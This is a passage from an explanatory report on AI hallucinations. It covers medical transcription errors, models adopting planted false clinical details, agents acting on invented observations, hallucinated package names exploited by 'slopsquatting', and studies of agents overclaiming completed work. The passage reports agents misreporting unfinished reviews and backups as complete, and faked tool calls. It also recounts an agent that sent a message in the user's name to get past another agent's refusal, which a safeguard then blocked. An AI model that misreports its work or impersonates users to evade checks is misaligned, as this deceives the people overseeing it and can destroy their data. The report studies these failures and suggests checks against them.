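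Hallucinations were more common for speakers who made long pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia, a language disorder. An average rate of 1% may therefore understate the risk for the patients who find it hardest to correct the record. Pauses are also normal in a consultation, for example while a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

Recordings without speech offer an easy test for invented text, because anything the model transcribes is a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% for the same model on a different collection of sounds. Adjusting the model's internal signals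 as it ran cut this to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. A simpler precaution is to remove silent stretches before transcription, though software that cuts too much could remove a quiet patient's answer.

### When the false detail is already there

Medical records contain mistakes, and a model may repeat or build on them. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* by putting one made-up detail into each of 300 short patient cases. Six models accepted or elaborated on the detail in 50–82% of cases. A prompt designed to prevent this lowered the average from 66% to 44%.

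*New Model, Old Risks?*, the follow-up by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), reports that without a protective prompt, GPT-5 adopted the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Adding a single protective prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. A hospital that tested the model without such a prompt would get a very different impression of its safety from one that tested the complete product.

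These rates measure how models respond to false details planted in their input. Suppose one referral letter in 50 contains such a detail. A model with a 65% rate would be misled by 1.3% of all letters, or about 0.15% with the protective prompt. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes the original experiment as unlike real-world use because the researchers misled the models on purpose. That is a fair objection to the rate, but false details also enter records unintentionally. If a scribe invents diabetes in one note, the next model that reads the note receives the same kind of false detail.

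HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a later experiment that tested 20 models with more realistic material. Researchers added a single false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes, which were one of three sources of misinformation in the tests. Eyal Klang, who worked on the study, warned that a model could repeat such a recommendation as though it were standard care.

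Whether repeating a source's mistake counts as an error depends on the task. A summarising tool that repeats a false diagnosis from a letter has arguably worked correctly, but a tool that recommends treatment should check the diagnosis.

### What hospitals should ask for

Regulators may treat a scribe as a medical device, depending on the country and the software's intended use, so a hospital has to check the status of the particular product. The hospital can't infer from that status alone how often the product invents a dose.

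In a review that Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite, only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patients, and only two tested a system on data from another institution. The team's own search covered 216 papers, 98% of which followed no reporting standard. In their 24-item checklist, they ask researchers to publish their prompts in full, explain how they detected hallucinations and have at least two independent experts review the output. They wrote it partly for regulators and healthcare organisations that evaluate commercial tools, but it is voluntary, and they recommend pilot testing without requiring it.

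A purchaser can set stricter terms. The Davis pilot shows that a local trial needn't take much of doctors' time, since they took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form for each note. A hospital could also have a second clinician compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings, which the pilot did not do, where patients have agreed to this. The hospital should count omissions as well as inventions, and report the serious errors that remained after the doctor signed.

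## Invented actions and results reported by AI agents

An AI agent can act on its own inventions, whereas an invented sentence in a clinical note has no effect until someone reads it. The agent works in a loop in which the model reads its instructions, the record of its earlier actions and the latest output from its tools, such as a web page or an error message, then chooses an action and receives the result. Whatever the model writes becomes part of the record it reads at the next step, so an invented file or test result can lead to another action within seconds.

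*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message two employees about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click didn't work and the page still showed Mike's chat. The agent carried on as if the page had changed, and it sent Mark's password to Mike.

### Testing agents at risky moments

MIRAGE-Bench (unrelated to the similarly named study of missing images) counts an action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its history or what it can currently observe. The definition covers clicking a button that isn't on the page, but not mistakes caused by unfamiliarity with the software, such as opening the wrong page. It also covers repeating a completed step, which may be poor planning more than invention.

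Agents rarely take the same path twice, which makes their hallucinations hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments, including simulated offices and websites, and looked for situations that often led to hallucinations. They saved everything the agent could see just before the risky decision, then gave this snapshot to each model and asked only for the next action. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write variations of the snapshots, which enlarged the test, and to judge whether each action was faithful, hallucinated or in between. An agent that kept searching for a missing field without reporting that it was missing, for example, fell in between.

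The table gives the range of hallucination rates for the 11 models with complete results.

| Situation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| The goal is impossible, such as filling in a field the form doesn't have | 41–65% |
| Somebody asks the agent a question it has no information to answer | 32–50% |
| The history contains repeated actions that achieved nothing | 23–59% |
| An action didn't have the expected effect | 21–56% |
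| The instructions are ambiguous, incomplete or misleading | 20–49% |
| The history contains an action that produced an error | 19–40% |
| A pop-up appears | 0–15% |

Overall rates ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. These models are now old, and the researchers chose moments at which agents tend to fail, so the figures don't measure how often an agent hallucinates in ordinary work. The judge also agreed with human labels on only 76% of a sample of 160 cases, so small differences between models mean little. The high rates for impossible goals are more informative. An agent given an impossible goal should stop and report the problem, which is equivalent to saying "I don't know".

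### Packages that don't exist

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code that they install from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails. But an attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the names they invent and upload malicious packages under those names, so that the installation succeeds. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that when an agent installs such a package by itself, the attacker's code may run in the agent's environment and steal data.

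The original study, by Spracklen and colleagues, tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on 576,000 pieces of code. Invented names made up an average of 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models, and the models invented 205,474 different names in total. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate similar to those of the commercial models, but the lowest rate was no lower than the lowest in the original study.

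Churilov's first results were about a quarter higher, largely because Churilov had counted some correct code as hallucinated. For example, a Python program loads the image-processing package opencv-python with the line "import cv2", so a checker that searches the registry for "cv2" may wrongly report that name as invented. Churilov corrected this and checked the names against the live registries.

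All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers have been slow to exploit this. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared on a registry within about six months, and one of those is known to have carried malware. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the models' answers contained an invented package. If the models invented the registered names as often as the others, about three answers in 10,000 would contain one. But an attacker would choose the names that models invent most often, so the risk could rise quickly.

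Some models are much worse than these five. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a programmer's own computer. The models invented packages at rates of 0–10% on routine prompts and 40–73% on prompts designed to provoke inventions.

Checking whether a package exists doesn't catch the dangerous case, in which an attacker has published a package under the invented name. Raj and Sahu therefore add a second check for suspicious names and registry details. For an agent that installs packages unsupervised, it is safer to allow only packages on an approved list.

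### Claims of finished work

Agents also invent results in their final reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review tasks, such as checking a collection of mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. The prompts asked each agent to explain what its review had covered. The researchers used the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome.

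| Model | Covered every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed to have covered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

The AI agents falsely described 53% of the incomplete reviews as complete and did not mention the gap in another 27%. The false claims are plainly hallucinations. The omissions are also misleading, because a client who asked what the review covered will assume that it covered everything.

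Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their readers knew that the review still had to be finished. Requiring agents to share the work with other agents led to more complete reviews, but at least 83% of each model's incomplete reviews still didn't disclose the gap.

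The team made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates are probably too high for easy work. Developers' own tests can produce very different results. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic measured a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also reports fewer false claims of completion than from previous models. The improvement may well be real, but Fable 5 still gave a misleading account in 40% of the file reviews, so buyers can't assume that a low rate on one kind of task will hold for another.

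Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that agents had written for software developers during real work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The developers had agreed to share their sessions and worked on public projects, so the rate may differ inside companies.

Few of these claims described wholly imaginary work. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated what real work had achieved, and only 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, and reported "Done" after uploading the result to the wrong place. In another, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version. A reviewer who checked only whether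 the tests and the health check had happened would have accepted both reports.

A reviewer with limited time would do well to check claims of success first. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined agents that built or improved other agents, comparing their final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the agent's log. It caught 87% of the unsupported claims, while the same underlying model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

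### Mistake or deception

Checking a report against the log can prove that the report is false, but not that the model had the truth available and wrote something else on purpose. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by defining overclaiming as a report that contradicts evidence in the agent's context, whether or not the model meant to deceive. They distinguish it from hallucination, which researchers usually judge against the input or knowledge of the world. But the log is part of the model's input, so a false claim about it is also content that the input doesn't support.

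The best evidence of deception available to an outsider is written reasoning that contradicts the report. Anthropic's system card describes an incident in which Fable 5.1 told a second agent to post a code review, and the second agent refused to do so without a direct order from the user. Fable's reasoning noted that a message from another agent "isn't consent", and that the first message in a new session might pass as the user's instruction. It then started a new agent with a message in the user's name, which stated that the user had written the review. The user had written only "post". A safeguard blocked the command. The false message followed from a plan that the model had written down, whether or not models have beliefs.

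Another incident looks more like a mistake. Fable 5.1 was counting alerts that no human had answered, and it reset the count because a user had supposedly written "well done Claude!". Neither the message nor the named user was real. Anthropic calls the behaviour erratic and quotes no reasoning in which the model recognised that the message was invented.

Most cases are harder to classify because the necessary evidence is missing. Users may see only a summary of an agent's reasoning, or none of it. Even the full reasoning may not mention the false claim, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. Developers can also examine the model's internal activity, which is how Anthropic found signs of "knowing fabrication". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a related method for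 Mythos 5.2, in which a judge scores how strongly the internal evidence connects a state, such as awareness of being tested, to a choice the model made. Customers can't run such a test on a model whose internals are secret.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't establish whether its false report was deliberate. If it replies "You're right, I never ran the tests", it may only have reread the log since making the report.

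Training could lead agents to make false reports whether or not they plan to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may reward a convincing summary without checking the work, or that a model rarely encountered training tasks that it claimed to have finished but hadn't. They cite OpenAI's explanation that graders had rewarded o3 for attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete file reviews.

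### A backup that never ran

Suppose an architecture firm asks an agent to copy 12 years of drawings to a new archive so it can clear the old server. The agent reports "Backup completed successfully", but its log contains no backup command. If the office manager checks the log before deleting the originals, she notices the missing command, runs the backup and loses ten minutes. If a script instead deletes the originals as soon as the agent reports success, the firm may lose the drawings.

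The first case can still be serious even though nothing bad happened, because the check lowers only the escape probability. A manager who believed the report would delete the drawings, just as the script does. The last two rows below assume that the firm receives five false reports a year and that the manager misses one in ten.

| | The manager checks the log | The script deletes the originals |
|---|---|---|
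| Worst credible result | The firm loses its only copy of the drawings | The firm loses its only copy of the drawings |
| Severity | Serious | Serious |
| Escape probability | 10% | 100% |
| Expected losses of an archive per year | 0.5 | 5 |

The grade would be moderate if the originals stayed on the server and another backup ran every night, because the worst credible result would be losing a day's work in a disk failure. It would be critical if the files were a hospital's current medication records.

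The manager should check the log for the date, source and destination as well as the word "success", and open a few of the copied drawings. A success message might be genuine but come from the previous night or from a backup of a different folder, just as the health check examined the wrong version.

A separate program, rather than the agent's report, should trigger the script. The program can compare every copied file with its original and allow the deletion only if they match. The firm could also keep deleted files for 30 days, but that would lower the severity only if somebody was likely to notice the loss in that time, and people may not open an old archive for a year.

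Now suppose the agent's reasoning contained the line "The backup tool isn't responding, so I'll report success." The drawings would still be lost, so the severity grade for the false report should stay the same. But an agent that hides one failure may hide others, which is a good reason to record concealment as a separate failure mode, with a grade that depends on what else the agent controls, and to raise the estimates of likelihood and escape probability for the agent's other reports.

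The remedy depends on the explanation. If the agent misread an unclear message from the backup tool, the firm can make the tool's failures more obvious. If the agent hid the failure, the firm should restrict what it can do, recheck its earlier reports and keep the logs where it can't alter them. Logs can also be false. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation into the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The firm often won't be able to tell which explanation is right, but comparing the copies with the originals protects the drawings in either case, as long as the agent can't alter the comparison program.
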